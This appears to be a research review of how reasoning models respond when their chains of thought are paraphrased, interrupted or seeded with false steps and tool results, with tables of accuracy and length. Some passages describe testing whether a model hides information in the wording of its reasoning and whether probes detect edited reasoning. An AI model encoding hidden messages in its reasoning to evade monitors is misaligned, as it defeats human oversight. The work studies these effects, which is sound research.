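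These results show that paraphrasing can cause errors even when the prompt calls preserving the exact meaning the "absolute priority", as it did here. In contrast, Lanham's group had earlier found that paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy. The new results don't show whether the errors came from lost content or from the new style.

### Formal prose as a cue

In von Recum's example, the original trace begins "Okay, so I need to solve this problem where". The paraphrase begins "To solve this problem, I need to find" and includes a promise to go step by step. Ordinary chat models start worked solutions this way. Qwen, which wrote the paraphrase, is an ordinary chat model and was prompted to write as an expert mathematician.

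Worked solutions usually go straight to the answer. A language model trained on many of them is likely to continue text that starts like a worked solution in the same way, without trying alternatives or checking the result. The missing expressions of doubt would then be only one part of a wider change in the reasoning, and restoring a few of them would have little effect.

This would also explain why the paraphrase did more harm than the correct step, even though the same model wrote both. After one added step, most of the text before the cut is still in the tested model's own style, so the model can return to that style, but a paraphrase removes it entirely.

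The amount of reworded text is a less likely cause. The paraphrase rewords about nine times as much text at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1, yet the average loss on maths for the six affected models falls from 14.1 points at t = 0.1 to 2.9 at t = 0.9 (own calculation). This is not conclusive, because a later cut also leaves less to solve, but if every reworded sentence added to the damage, the effect should have been clearer. Napa and colleagues wrote prompts for paraphrasing a single step and for paraphrasing the entire first half of a trace. Comparing accuracy after these two changes, at the same cut, would test this directly.

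The paraphrased style may also distract the models simply because it is unfamiliar. Their internal activations differ between paraphrased and original reasoning, as a later section describes, but that difference isn't necessarily harmful. QwQ might have been unaffected because its developer also made the model that wrote the paraphrases. But DeepSeek also built four of the affected models on Qwen models, so this can't be the full explanation.

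Some evidence from training suggests that familiar wording helps. In an experiment in *Shape of Thought* (2025), a larger model reworded solutions written by people, and a model with 2 billion parameters then trained on the reworded versions. The rewording slightly lowered the text's perplexity for the small model, a measure of how unexpected the text is, from 3.996 to 3.873. Accuracy after training was 20%, compared with 17% for the original solutions. Both changes are small, and learning from a text is different from continuing it.

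In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Fabien Roger tested whether Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet hides information in the wording of its reasoning. For example, a model could use a bulleted list instead of a numbered one to record something for later. Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of the model. He then trained the base model, which had not yet learned to reason this way, on either the originals or the paraphrases. The two versions' accuracy on a set of competition problems differed by only about 1.4 points (calculated here from Roger's remark that five times the gap would be about 7 points). The results were slightly worse when he paraphrased the traces in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent.

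So a model can reason well in paraphrased prose if it has trained on it, which counts against the idea that the rewording destroys something essential. But Roger's paraphrases seem to have kept the model's expressions of doubt. In one trace, the model wrote that it was making the problem too complicated and would rethink it. The paraphrase was "This is wrong. Let's try something different," which is blunter and less accurate, because the calculations up to that point were correct. The result is therefore also compatible with von Recum's explanation.

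Roger also briefly tried changing the reasoning while the model was writing it. Asking the model to divide its reasoning into tagged blocks, without any rewording, lowered accuracy by 7%. If an unusual layout alone can lower accuracy, a study of paraphrasing needs a control for unfamiliar text.

### Whether less doubt leads to more errors

Other work on the link between doubt and accuracy points in different directions.

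*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compares traces from ten reasoning models on maths and science questions. Among attempts at the same question, shorter ones were more often correct, and so were those with a smaller share of reviewing text. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that models need doubt to be accurate. A model probably reviews more when an attempt is going badly, so the reviewing could be a result of the trouble and still be useful.

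*Beyond Model Scaling* (2026), by contrast, gives some evidence that transition words can help R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the affected models. The researchers sampled 16 traces per question and kept the questions that the model got right in some traces and wrong in others. They split the traces at transition words and checked whether the model had already found the right answer before each one. They conclude that such words can improve accuracy by extending the reasoning, if the model uses them judiciously. This evidence also comes from comparing unaltered traces.

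Von Recum's test, which added "Wait" after the intervention, comes closer to testing the cause. After an early paraphrase, this raised majority robustness by 3.0 points. Though small, the gain may be a substantial part of the loss, because the paraphrase had lowered average accuracy on these logic puzzles by only about 5 points compared with a correct step.

The test is also a weak check of the paper's explanation, which is that the model writes with less doubt for the rest of the trace. One "Wait" at the start may prompt a single check, but the model can still imitate the formal prose before it. The small gain is therefore evidence against the idea that a single word of doubt would have prevented most of the errors, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the models needed doubt throughout. Running the same test on the science problems, where the loss was more than twice as large,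 would be more informative.

Comparing the doubt rates of QwQ and EXAONE after a paraphrase with those of the other models would test this explanation without requiring new continuations. The published rates are averages, and the chart that separates the models leaves out these two. If their doubt rates fell as much as the others' did, then losing doubt did them no harm, and we would still need to explain why it harms only some models. The explanation would be much more plausible if their doubt rates stayed up.

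### Three paraphrases that would separate the explanations

The original paraphrase changed the doubt expressed in the prefix, its style and sometimes its content together. Three other versions would change them separately. The table shows what each explanation predicts, where "same loss" means a loss about as large as the one after Qwen's paraphrase.

| Version of the prefix | If lost doubt is the cause | If formal or unfamiliar style is the cause | If lost content is the cause |
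|---|---|---|---|
| Formal paraphrase that keeps every expression of doubt | Little loss | Same loss | Same loss |
| Original text without its expressions of doubt | Same loss | Little loss | Little loss |
| Paraphrase by the tested model in its own style | Little loss | Little loss | Same loss |

The causes may well combine, in which case the results would fall in between.

The simplest way to do the formal paraphrase is to mark the expressions of doubt and have the rewriting model copy them word for word. If the rewriting model changes "Wait, is that right?" to "It remains to verify this result" and the reasoning model then fails to recover, this could mean either that doubt doesn't help or that only the familiar words trigger a check.

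Removing only the doubt is difficult because deleting "Maybe" turns a suggestion into a claim, and deleting "no, that's wrong" makes a rejected step look accepted. Deleting the rejected step as well would introduce another effect, because *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* reports that removing failed attempts from incorrect traces substantially raised accuracy. The safest first step would be to remove only words and sentences that carry no other information, such as "Hmm" or "Let me double-check that", and to keep real corrections.

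*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a usable prompt for producing the version in the model's own style. Under this prompt, the model must rephrase a piece of reasoning in its own writing style, keep the same arguments, stay within 20% of the original length, and stop mid-sentence if the original does. The prompt seems to need a few of the model's own reasoning traces as examples, because a reasoning model may otherwise use the polished style of its final answers. Small models may not manage the task, since Roger found it very hard to get even Claude 3.5 Haiku to paraphrase long texts.

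The request to paraphrase should also not ask for better reasoning, because improved reasoning might raise accuracy and hide the effect of the new wording. *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement* (2025) describes training in which models rewrote their own reasoning to improve its quality, which gave a better trade-off between accuracy and length than earlier methods for shortening traces.

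All three new versions would be best tested on the science problems at t = 0.1, with R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which each lost more than 20 points. Adding QwQ would show whether any of the new versions harms a model that the original paraphrase did not. Including the unedited control, there would be four conditions. Eight continuations per condition for each of 231 problems and three models come to 22,176 (own calculation), less than 1% of what the original study sampled.

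## What recovery costs in extra reasoning

A model that recovers may write far more text on the way to the same answer. Von Recum and colleagues measured this as the percentage change in a trace's length, compared with the same model's original trace on the same problem. They removed the inserted text first:

$$\text{change} = 100 \times \left(\frac{\text{new length} - \text{inserted text}}{\text{original length}} - 1\right)$$

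After the Wikipedia text, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces grew by an average of 54%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's grew by 665%. At those rates, a 4,000-token trace would grow to 6,160 tokens for the 14B model and 30,600 for the 1.5B model.

### The cost of each intervention

The table shows the percentage change in trace length, averaged over the five timesteps. Phi-4-reasoning-plus has its own column because its traces grew enormously however they were altered. The medians and means were calculated for this report.

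| Intervention | Range of the other eight models | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Median of all nine | Mean of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 0 to +14 | +404 | +6 | +50 |
| Paraphrase | −62 to +238 | +331 | −37 | +28 |
| Random characters | +6 to +111 | +502 | +18 | +86 |
| Wikipedia text | +53 to +665 | +625 | +158 | +229 |
| Wrong step | +9 to +32 | +390 | +16 | +58 |
| Invented fact | +11 to +66 | +392 | +20 | +64 |
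| Unrelated chain of thought | +21 to +146 | +441 | +35 | +96 |

For the typical model, a wrong step lengthened the reasoning by only about 9 percentage points more than a correct one did (own calculation). Real errors probably add somewhat more, since some of the steps labeled wrong were probably correct.

The Wikipedia text adds by far the most reasoning. For comparison, a model that discarded its reasoning at the cut and started again would add 10% at t = 0.1 and 90% at t = 0.9, or 50% on average, if its second attempt were as long as its first. All nine models exceeded that average after the Wikipedia text, though EXAONE-Deep-32B (+53%), R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (+54%) and R1-Distill-Llama-8B (+57%) did so only slightly. So keeping the partial solution saved no reasoning on average, even though most of the models still reached the right answer.

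According to the paper, the two neutral changes, Wikipedia text and random characters, add the most reasoning, often more than 50%. The results for Wikipedia text support this, but random characters added more than 50% for only three of the nine models, and the typical model wrote more after an unrelated opening than after random characters.

### How the averages mislead

For a correct step, the mean increase in reasoning is 50%, but Phi accounts for nearly all of that. The other eight models each added 14% or less.

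After the paraphrase, seven of the nine models wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter, but Phi and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano (+238%) pull the mean change up to +28%. This explains why the paper's text describes paraphrasing as shortening traces, while its table of results by timestep, which averages over all nine models, shows increases at every point, from 51% at t = 0.1 to 15% at t = 0.7. The text also overstates the typical effect, at about −60% "for most models", when only three of the nine are close to that.

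Averaging percentages exaggerates growth because a trace can't shrink by more than 100% but can grow without limit. If one trace doubles and another halves, the average change is +25%. Averaging the logarithms of the length ratios avoids this because doubling and halving cancel out. For the paraphrase, this method changes the average from +28% to −19% (own calculation).

The headline figures also overstate the increase for a typical model and greatly understate it for the worst-affected one. Von Recum's group reports that neutral and adversarial changes increased reasoning by more than 200% in the abstract and by up to 250% in the introduction. These figures probably come from the nine-model averages for the Wikipedia text, which lie between 218% and 239% at every timestep.

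### Why Phi's traces grew so much

Phi's traces were five times as long after a correct step, which shouldn't require any recovery, so something else must have lengthened them. Phi looks fairly ordinary when its length after a correct step is used as the baseline. Its traces were then 3% shorter after a wrong step, 8% longer after an unrelated opening and 44% longer after the Wikipedia text (own calculation).

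The sampling settings are one possible cause. The group sampled every continuation at a temperature of 0.6 instead of using each model's recommended settings (a higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random). For the closely related Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Model Card* (2025) requires a temperature of 0.8, sampling from only the 50 most likely tokens, and a fixed set of instructions before the user's question. The group doesn't say whether it kept those instructions in the continuations. A low temperature can make a model repeat itself, but it would be surprising if so small a difference caused a fivefold increase.

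Phi's training is another possible explanation. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the reward for a wrong answer rose from −1 to −0.5 as the response grew to 3,702 tokens, while a correct answer wasn't penalized for length until 25,600 tokens. Microsoft wanted the model to think longer when it was wrong, and during training its wrong answers did lengthen faster than its correct ones. But the same training shaped the original traces, so it could explain the difference only if something in the continuations also made the model act as if it were failing.

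A few traces that never finish can't explain the increase either. On maths, Phi got at least 92% of its continuations right after a correct step, and a trace that hits the length limit usually produces no answer. Even if the other 8% had all grown from 4,000 tokens to the model's limit of 32,768, they would have added only about 58 percentage points to the average increase in length (own calculation).

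The paper's text lists both Phi-4-reasoning and the "plus" version among the models, but its tables of trace lengths include only the "plus" version, so the group might have mixed up the two models' traces. But according to Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning-plus* page, the "plus" version writes only about 50% more tokens than Phi-4-reasoning. The software that measured the reasoning might also have had an error. Letting Phi continue from unedited prefixes with the same settings would show whether the interventions contributed to the result.

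### Whether paraphrases really shorten the reasoning

The decreases after a paraphrase are also hard to interpret. The five cuts keep half of the original trace on average. If the paraphrase is as long as the text it replaces, even a model that stops reasoning immediately can't shorten its traces by more than 50% on average. But three models shorten theirs by 60% to 62%.

Either Qwen's paraphrases were much shorter than the originals, or the group treated the whole paraphrase as inserted text and left it out of the new length. In the second case, a model that reasoned for as long as before would show a 50% decrease, and QwQ-32B's −44% would mean it wrote slightly more than before. The paper doesn't specify which text counts as inserted here.

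The early cuts are more reliable. The authors report separately that at t = 0.1, paraphrasing shortened traces by 59% to 61% for four of the five models. The paraphrase replaces only a tenth of the trace there, so these models must have written much less. This still gives some support to the paper's explanation that losing doubt makes models stop sooner, but the explanation should rest on the early cuts rather than on the averages over all five cuts.

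### Irrelevant text in the prompt can have the opposite effect

Irrelevant text doesn't always lead to more reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put long passages of Shakespeare before a maths problem, in the user's message. This works with closed models too. Here are their results on 400 olympiad-level problems (the percentage changes are own calculations):

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, with Shakespeare | Change in tokens (%) | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | Accuracy, with Shakespeare (%) |
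|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43 | 74.5 | 67.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51 | 73.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14 | 82.8 | 80.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21 | 74.8 | 70.8 |

The largest decrease in the study was 74%, for Gemini on science questions that followed an unrelated question in the same chat.

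The models mostly cut back on checking their answers. On an easier set of maths problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer 12% sooner, and its reasoning after that answer was 36% shorter. To test whether the irrelevant text caused this, Rodionov's group took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. With only the problem in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within those tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the problem, it did so in 46% of cases and wrote "Wait" about half as often. The preceding reasoning was identical in both conditions, so the difference must come from the prompt.

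The most likely reason for the conflict with von Recum's results is where the text appears. Rodionov and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B briefly wrote that the Shakespeare was irrelevant and continued. The Wikipedia paragraph replaces a step in the model's own reasoning, so the model has to work out what it was doing. But the two studies also used different models, problems and amounts of text. Testing the same paragraph in both places, with the same model and problems, would show whether its position explains the difference.

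The content of the text may matter too. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) also added distracting text to the prompt and sorted it by its similarity to the question. The models wrote more and were less accurate when the distractors were more similar to the question, but longer distractors did not lead to longer output. The most similar distractors were probably those that a language model had written specifically for each question, so they could have had this effect because they were misleading, not because they were similar. In von Recum's study, by contrast, invented facts lengthened the reasoning far less than an encyclopedia paragraph did, although they resemble the problem much more.

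### What this means for systems that use tools

Suppose a system puts search results into a model's reasoning, and its operator pays for each token. If 5% of the traces contain an irrelevant result and each of those grows by 158%, the median for the Wikipedia text, total reasoning rises by about 8%. If each grows by 665%, as with the 1.5B model, the total rises by 33% (own calculation, assuming that all the original traces are equally long). The operator may find the average bill tolerable even though a few users wait several times as long for an answer.

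Extra reasoning can cause wrong answers when output length is limited. Microsoft's page for the hosted version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus lists a maximum output of 4,096 tokens. A 2,000-token trace fits within that limit, but if it grew by 158%, it would exceed the limit at 5,160 tokens. If the tests allowed longer traces, a system with such a limit would recover less often than the accuracy scores suggest.

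If software can detect a bad search result, deleting it and letting the model continue from the preceding text should take less reasoning than leaving the model to recover. The results for the Wikipedia text suggest that even starting over would take less reasoning on average.

These percentages may not carry over to harder problems. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty. The problems in Von Recum's paper were easy enough for a 1.5B model, and that paper doesn't give the length of the original traces. If a digression adds a fixed 2,000 tokens, it lengthens a 4,000-token trace by 50% but a 20,000-token trace by only 10%.

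A tester who wants to measure the cost of recovery should therefore report:

- The length of the original traces in tokens, and the number of tokens added.
- The length after an unedited prefix with the same settings, which would have exposed the problem with Phi.
- The median change for each model, together with a high percentile such as the 95th, because rare, very long traces cause most of the trouble with delays and limits.
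- The change in total tokens, which is what determines the bill. If one trace grows from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and another from 10,000 to 10,500, the average increase is about 200%, but the total rises by only 41%.
- The cost of the inserted text. Von Recum's measure leaves it out, but a customer pays for it. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) counts input and output tokens at a fixed price ratio and sets the cost of the ordinary method to 100%, which makes such comparisons easy to read.
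- The share of traces that hit the length limit, and separate lengths for right and wrong answers. A model that writes 30,000 tokens and then fails has not paid for a recovery.

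## Where other tests found models less robust

Models recovered less often in five other studies. Yang and colleagues inserted reasoning about the wrong problem, as did Li and Goyal. Aravindan and Kejriwal altered partial solutions to grade-school maths problems. *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) changed digits in the results of long calculations. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) gave false tool results to agents, which are models that work by calling other software.

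These tests differ from the original study in at least five ways, so a lower score doesn't by itself contradict it.

| Study | Whose reasoning | Amount of false text | Plausibility | Problems | Claim to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Recum and colleagues | The model's own | Mostly one step | From plausible to nonsense | Solved once by every model | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Someone else's, from the first word | 10% to 100% of a trace | From off-topic to a full wrong solution | School science to competition maths | None |
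| Li and Goyal | The model's own, on two questions | 20% of a trace | Clearly off-topic | Maths and code the model had solved | None |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | The dataset's solution | One equation or a few remarks | Often absurd | Grade-school maths | In one of five changes |
| Cui and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1's | One to six digits | Very plausible | Arithmetic with long numbers | Labelled as the model's own earlier thought |
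| Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi | The agent's own | One tool result | Plausible | Short maths problems | A tool that the prompt said to use |

### Reasoning about the wrong problem

Yang's group started each chain of thought with text that the model hadn't written, so the model had no reasoning of its own to return to. The text was empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly changed version of the question, or a wrong solution to the right question. For a question about a polynomial, for example, the unrelated text might discuss photosynthesis, while the text about a changed version might calculate p(6) instead of p(8). The main test used R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and 2,064 questions in maths, science and programming.

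Every kind of text lowered accuracy, and in the worst case the model lost 92% of its original score. Yet the large models were almost always right when asked directly whether an unrelated text addressed the question.

They also read 30 failures of the 70B model after a short unrelated opening (the first 10% of a trace). In 28 of them, the model carried on with the unrelated question. In 29, it stopped at least once to check its work, but only its work on the wrong question. This is another reason not to treat words of doubt as a sign of recovery. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and full-length reasoning about the changed question, where it raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points. Even then, accuracy reached at most half its original level.

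Von Recum's group object that this set-up is unrealistic and closer to an attack through the prompt, because it uses none of the model's own reasoning. (Their reference list cites a paper on competitive programming by another Yang, but their description fits the paper discussed here.) The objection is fair, and it may explain why the results differ.

Li and Goyal kept varying amounts of a model's own reasoning, then interrupted it with the phrase "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of the model's reasoning about another question. On problems that every model could solve reliably, the average recovery rate was 74.9% in maths and 59.1% in programming. Interruptions at the very start did the most harm. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B recovered from these 21.0% of the time, compared with 70.5% when it kept the first fifth of its own reasoning.

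Models usually restate the problem at the start, and Li and Goyal think this anchors the later reasoning. When they kept the model's first paragraph before the distraction, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score at the start (the 0% cut) rose from 21.0% to 74.5%. But scores also changed at later cuts, where the first paragraph should already have been present. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score at the 20% cut rose from 66% to 94%. The modified test probably changed something else too, so the comparison between the 0% and 20% cuts is the safer evidence.

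The original study made no changes in roughly the first tenth of the trace, by which point most models have restated the problem. That would explain only part of the gap between the studies, because R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also recovered less often at the later cuts in Li and Goyal's test. It recovered 62% to 67% of the time there, compared with 82% to 87% after a single off-topic sentence in the original study. Harder problems are unlikely to explain the difference, because Li and Goyal used a stricter rule for selecting problems.

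The amount of off-topic text is a better explanation. A fifth of a trace contains a new problem and the start of its solution, while a single sentence names a new topic. Adding text beyond a fifth seems to matter less. When Li and Goyal doubled the distraction to two-fifths of a trace, average recovery on each model's own set of problems fell only from 51.4% to 47.5% (own calculation, using the four cuts that both versions share). Using distractions written by other models also made little difference, with 14 of the 15 scores changing by less than 5 points.

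### Helpful reasoning from another model

Li and Goyal also ran the reverse test, on problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They started the model's reasoning with the first 20% to 80% of a trace from a stronger model. None of the ten models tested solved more than 9.2% of the maths problems they had in common. The models could already have solved up to 12.5% of such problems without help, so the partial traces may not have helped.

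Scores were higher on each model's individual set, averaging 26.7%. But 18.6% of the stronger model's fragments already contained the right answer. Models sometimes rejected that answer and went on to a wrong one.

This agrees with the original study, in which the 1.5B model gained almost nothing when it finished traces that QwQ had started. Unfamiliar text alone was not the obstacle, since the models still succeeded at least 98% of the time when they continued another model's reasoning on problems they could always solve alone. That makes it less likely that the original study's paraphrases did harm merely because the tested model had not written them. However, the stronger models here were also reasoning models, so their text was probably closer in style to the tested models' own than the paraphrases were.

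### Errors in a calculation

Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models the first steps of a solution, with and without a change, and compared the results. They tested each type of change on 100 problems. The last column below shows how much more of its accuracy a model keeps when it is ten times larger, based on a regression line fitted to all 13 models.

| Change | Average loss (points) | Largest loss (points) | Gain per tenfold increase in size (points) |
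|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 18.0 | 58 (Ministral 3B) | 19.4 |
| Converted units | 8.6 | 33 (Ministral 3B) | 6.5 |
| False claim by the problem's author | 2.8 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.6 |
| Skipped steps | 2.2 | 15 (Ministral 3B) | 3.1 |
| Extra steps | 0.4 | 6 (Ministral 3B) | 0.6 |

The paper's headline loss of 50% to 60% from arithmetic errors applies only to the two smallest models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The two open models with 8 billion parameters lost 29 and 35 points. In one example, the partial solution added 42 and 14 buttons to get 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 instead of correcting it to 56.

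These errors are no harder to spot than those in the original study, and the problems are easier. The larger losses are most likely due to the kind of model tested. Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, which lost between 25 and 56 points, have no reasoning training, and Tsui had already found that such models rarely correct errors in their own turn. They also tend to finish a grade-school problem in a few lines, which leaves little room to check their work.

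The row for extra steps shows little harm, but in the paper's examples the padded solution already contains the final answer. In the row for converted units, some answers marked wrong may be right in another unit, because many questions don't specify a unit for the answer.

Cui's group inserted errors that are much harder to notice. They took correct reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, changed digits in the results, and put the altered reasoning in the prompt with the line "Below is your previous thought." For 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, they changed the result from 159,973,388,714,262 to 159,973,389,714,262. R1 worked through the multiplication again and got the correct subtotals, but wrote the false total at the last addition.

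The group also gave five models six word problems with large numbers and changed one digit in each. R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the false digit every time, OpenAI's o1 did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. These rates are this report's own conversion of the group's scores, which run from 0.5 for a model that never adopts the digit to 1 for one that always does (o1 scored 0.67). Even when told outright that the earlier reasoning contained errors, Kimi and Doubao adopted the false digit every time.

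These scores are very uncertain. R1 gave no final answer to three of the six problems, so its score is based on the other three. o3-mini did worse with the prompt that warned of errors, but that is probably noise.

Still, the test exposes a gap in the original study. The wrong digit contradicts nothing in the problem, so a model can find it only by accurately redoing a long calculation, whereas the invented fact in the original study's example conflicted with the problem statement. Cui and colleagues report that models resisted better when more digits were wrong, and suggest that resistance depends on the size of the discrepancy. The position of the error also matters. Cui's group supplied a finished solution, which gives a model little reason to start again, whereas the model in the original study had to continue the work itself. Reasoning times in Cui's test fell by 60% or more in some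 cases.

### False results from a trusted tool

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi come closest to the practical worry about tools. Their agents solved 31 problems in algebra, calculus, number theory and arithmetic, using software for the calculations. A hidden program replaced one tool result per attempt with a plausible wrong one, nearly always the first. Here is the accuracy of the two models, in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

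| Condition | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool results | 100 | 100 |
| One false result, no check | 72.4 (55.2–86.2) | 81.5 (66.7–96.3) |
| One false result, optional check by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3 (65.5–93.1) | 80.0 (64.0–96.0) |
| One false result, compulsory re-check | 100 (87.7–100) | 100 (87.2–100) |

Both models could have done most of these calculations without the tools, but the prompt told them to use the tools instead of calculating by hand. That instruction gave them a reason to trust the false result, whereas models in the original study had no similar reason to trust an inserted step.

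The compulsory re-check worked well. In one case the tool returned only the root 8 for x² − 11x + 24 = 0. During its re-check, Haiku wrote that a quadratic equation usually has two solutions, factored the equation, and found the missing root 3. But re-checking may be harder in real systems, because the tool in this test gave a false result only once. In 11 of 55 attempts, the model repeated the call and got the right value. A tool with a permanent bug would return the same wrong value again.

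The optional check helped little because the models called on the fresh copy in only 7 of 54 attempts with a false result. They got all 7 right, but the authors warn that the models may have asked for help mainly when the error was easy to see.

Aravindan and Kejriwal attributed false claims to the problem's author, and average accuracy fell by only 2.8 points. This suggests that authority does not make an error more dangerous. However, those claims were often absurd, and the correct equation appeared right next to them, while the tool's results were plausible and had no correct value beside them. To isolate the effect of authority, a tester would have to present the same plausible wrong number as the model's own calculation, as a tool result and as a remark by the author.

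### Whether size protects

Von Recum and colleagues concluded that larger models are generally more robust. Yang's group found the opposite when the chain of thought opened with a short piece of unrelated text. The smallest R1-Distill model then scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and smaller models also did better in the s1.1 and EXAONE Deep families. The pattern weakened as the unrelated text got longer, and model size made hardly any difference when the text was full length.

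The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. The original finding depends mostly on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which Yang's group did not test. EXAONE-Deep-32B's failures after an early off-topic sentence are consistent with what Yang's group found.

Li and Goyal's results show how both findings can be true. The table gives recovery rates (%) on the shared maths problems, by how much of its own reasoning the model kept before the distraction. Each figure comes from 200 questions, so the margin of error is up to about ±7 points (own calculation).

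| Model | None | First 20% | First 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.0 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.5 | 77.0 | 80.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.0 | 70.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.0 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.5 | 74.5 | 82.5 |

In the R1-Distill family, the largest model performs worst of the three when the distraction comes first and best when it comes late. The first column resembles Yang's design, and the last resembles the original study's late interventions. Perhaps larger models are better at picking up whatever task seems to be in the text, which hurts them only while the reasoning doesn't contain the task they were given.

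That can't be the full explanation, because the smallest model in the Qwen3 family does best at every point. However, these models differ in training as well as size. Their developer trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning and distilled the two smaller ones from larger Qwen3 models.

The best evidence that larger models are more robust comes from tests with arithmetic errors. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's study, the open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters lost 29 to 58 points, while those with at least 109 billion lost 3 to 8. The authors had to guess the sizes of most of the closed models, but this comparison doesn't use those guesses. It includes no models between 8 and 109 billion parameters, the range of the larger models in the original study. Sonnet 5 also did better than Haiku 4.5 with false tool results, but their confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could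 easily be chance.

Larger models are probably better at noticing that a sum is wrong, which is part of being good at maths, but there is little evidence that size helps a model get back on topic.

### What training changes

Models of the same size can recover at very different rates. In Li and Goyal's study, four 32-billion-parameter models derived from versions of Qwen2.5-32B recovered 29.3% (LIMO), 33.4% (AM-Thinking), 69.8% (R1-Distill-Qwen) and 79.7% (QwQ) of the time on the shared maths problems. AM-Thinking had the best average of all 15 models on ordinary maths tests, at 82.6%. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on those tests but recovered 98.4% of the time.

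Li and Goyal found evidence that students inherit such weaknesses from their teachers. They trained small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students did about equally well on ordinary maths problems, but those trained on AM-Thinking's traces recovered from distractions significantly less often. Since the traces contained no wrong final answers, the weakness must come from something else in them, such as how the teacher reacts when an approach fails or how rarely that happens.

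The amount of training data may matter too. LIMO's developers trained it on only 817 carefully chosen examples. When Li and Goyal trained 3B models on similarly small sets, recovery varied widely between versions saved at different points in training, even when their scores on ordinary problems were similar. Models trained on about 8,000 examples were much more consistent. A developer who picks a version by its ordinary test scores could therefore pick a fragile one without knowing it.

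When more training on AM-Thinking's traces had stopped helping its students, Li and Goyal continued training them with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9%, closing the gap to the students of the other two teachers, while scores on ordinary problems improved by 5.4% to 7.6%. Li and Goyal suggest that supervised training shows a model only successful reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning also exposes it to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering, but they haven't tested this explanation.

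Two of the public models fit the same pattern. Other developers made DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On the shared maths problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B recovers 82.4% of the time and DeepMath-1.5B 88.0%, compared with 60.6% for the model they started from. But AM-Thinking-32B also went through reinforcement learning after distillation, and it fails to recover two-thirds of the time.

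## Whether models can tell that their reasoning was changed

In nearly all the tests so far, the model had to recover from text it had not written. If a model can detect that such text is not its own, it may be more likely to correct errors there than in its own reasoning. A high recovery rate after planted errors would then be weak evidence that the model recovers from errors it makes itself.

An edit may change a model's internal activations, cause a visible reaction, or lead the model to correctly report that someone changed the text. These effects are easy to confuse. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reacted visibly when it dismissed the paragraph about slavery as unrelated, but it could have written the same about a digression of its own.

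### Differences in the activations

Von Recum and colleagues looked for internal differences with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results, and gives one of two answers depending on the total. For each type of intervention, they took 600 edited and 600 unedited traces, ended each with a blank line, and recorded the activations at the last token in every layer (each successive stage of the model's computation). They trained a probe for each layer on 960 of the examples and tested it on the other 240.

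The probes' accuracy jumped right after the first layer and then changed little. It was highest on the paraphrase, at up to 0.996, or about one mistake in 240 (own calculation).

This shows that the activations contain information that separates paraphrased traces from original ones. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the information is about editing. A model has to represent the style of the text so far to continue in it, so the probes may only be detecting the paraphrase's formal prose, which most human readers would also notice. The paper also suggests that the result hints at models preferring their own style, but probes can't measure preference. Testing the probes on formal passages that the model wrote itself would show whether they detect anything beyond style.

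An internal difference also needn't lead to a visible reaction. The paraphrase was the easiest change for the probes to detect, but it was the only one after which the models expressed less doubt than usual.

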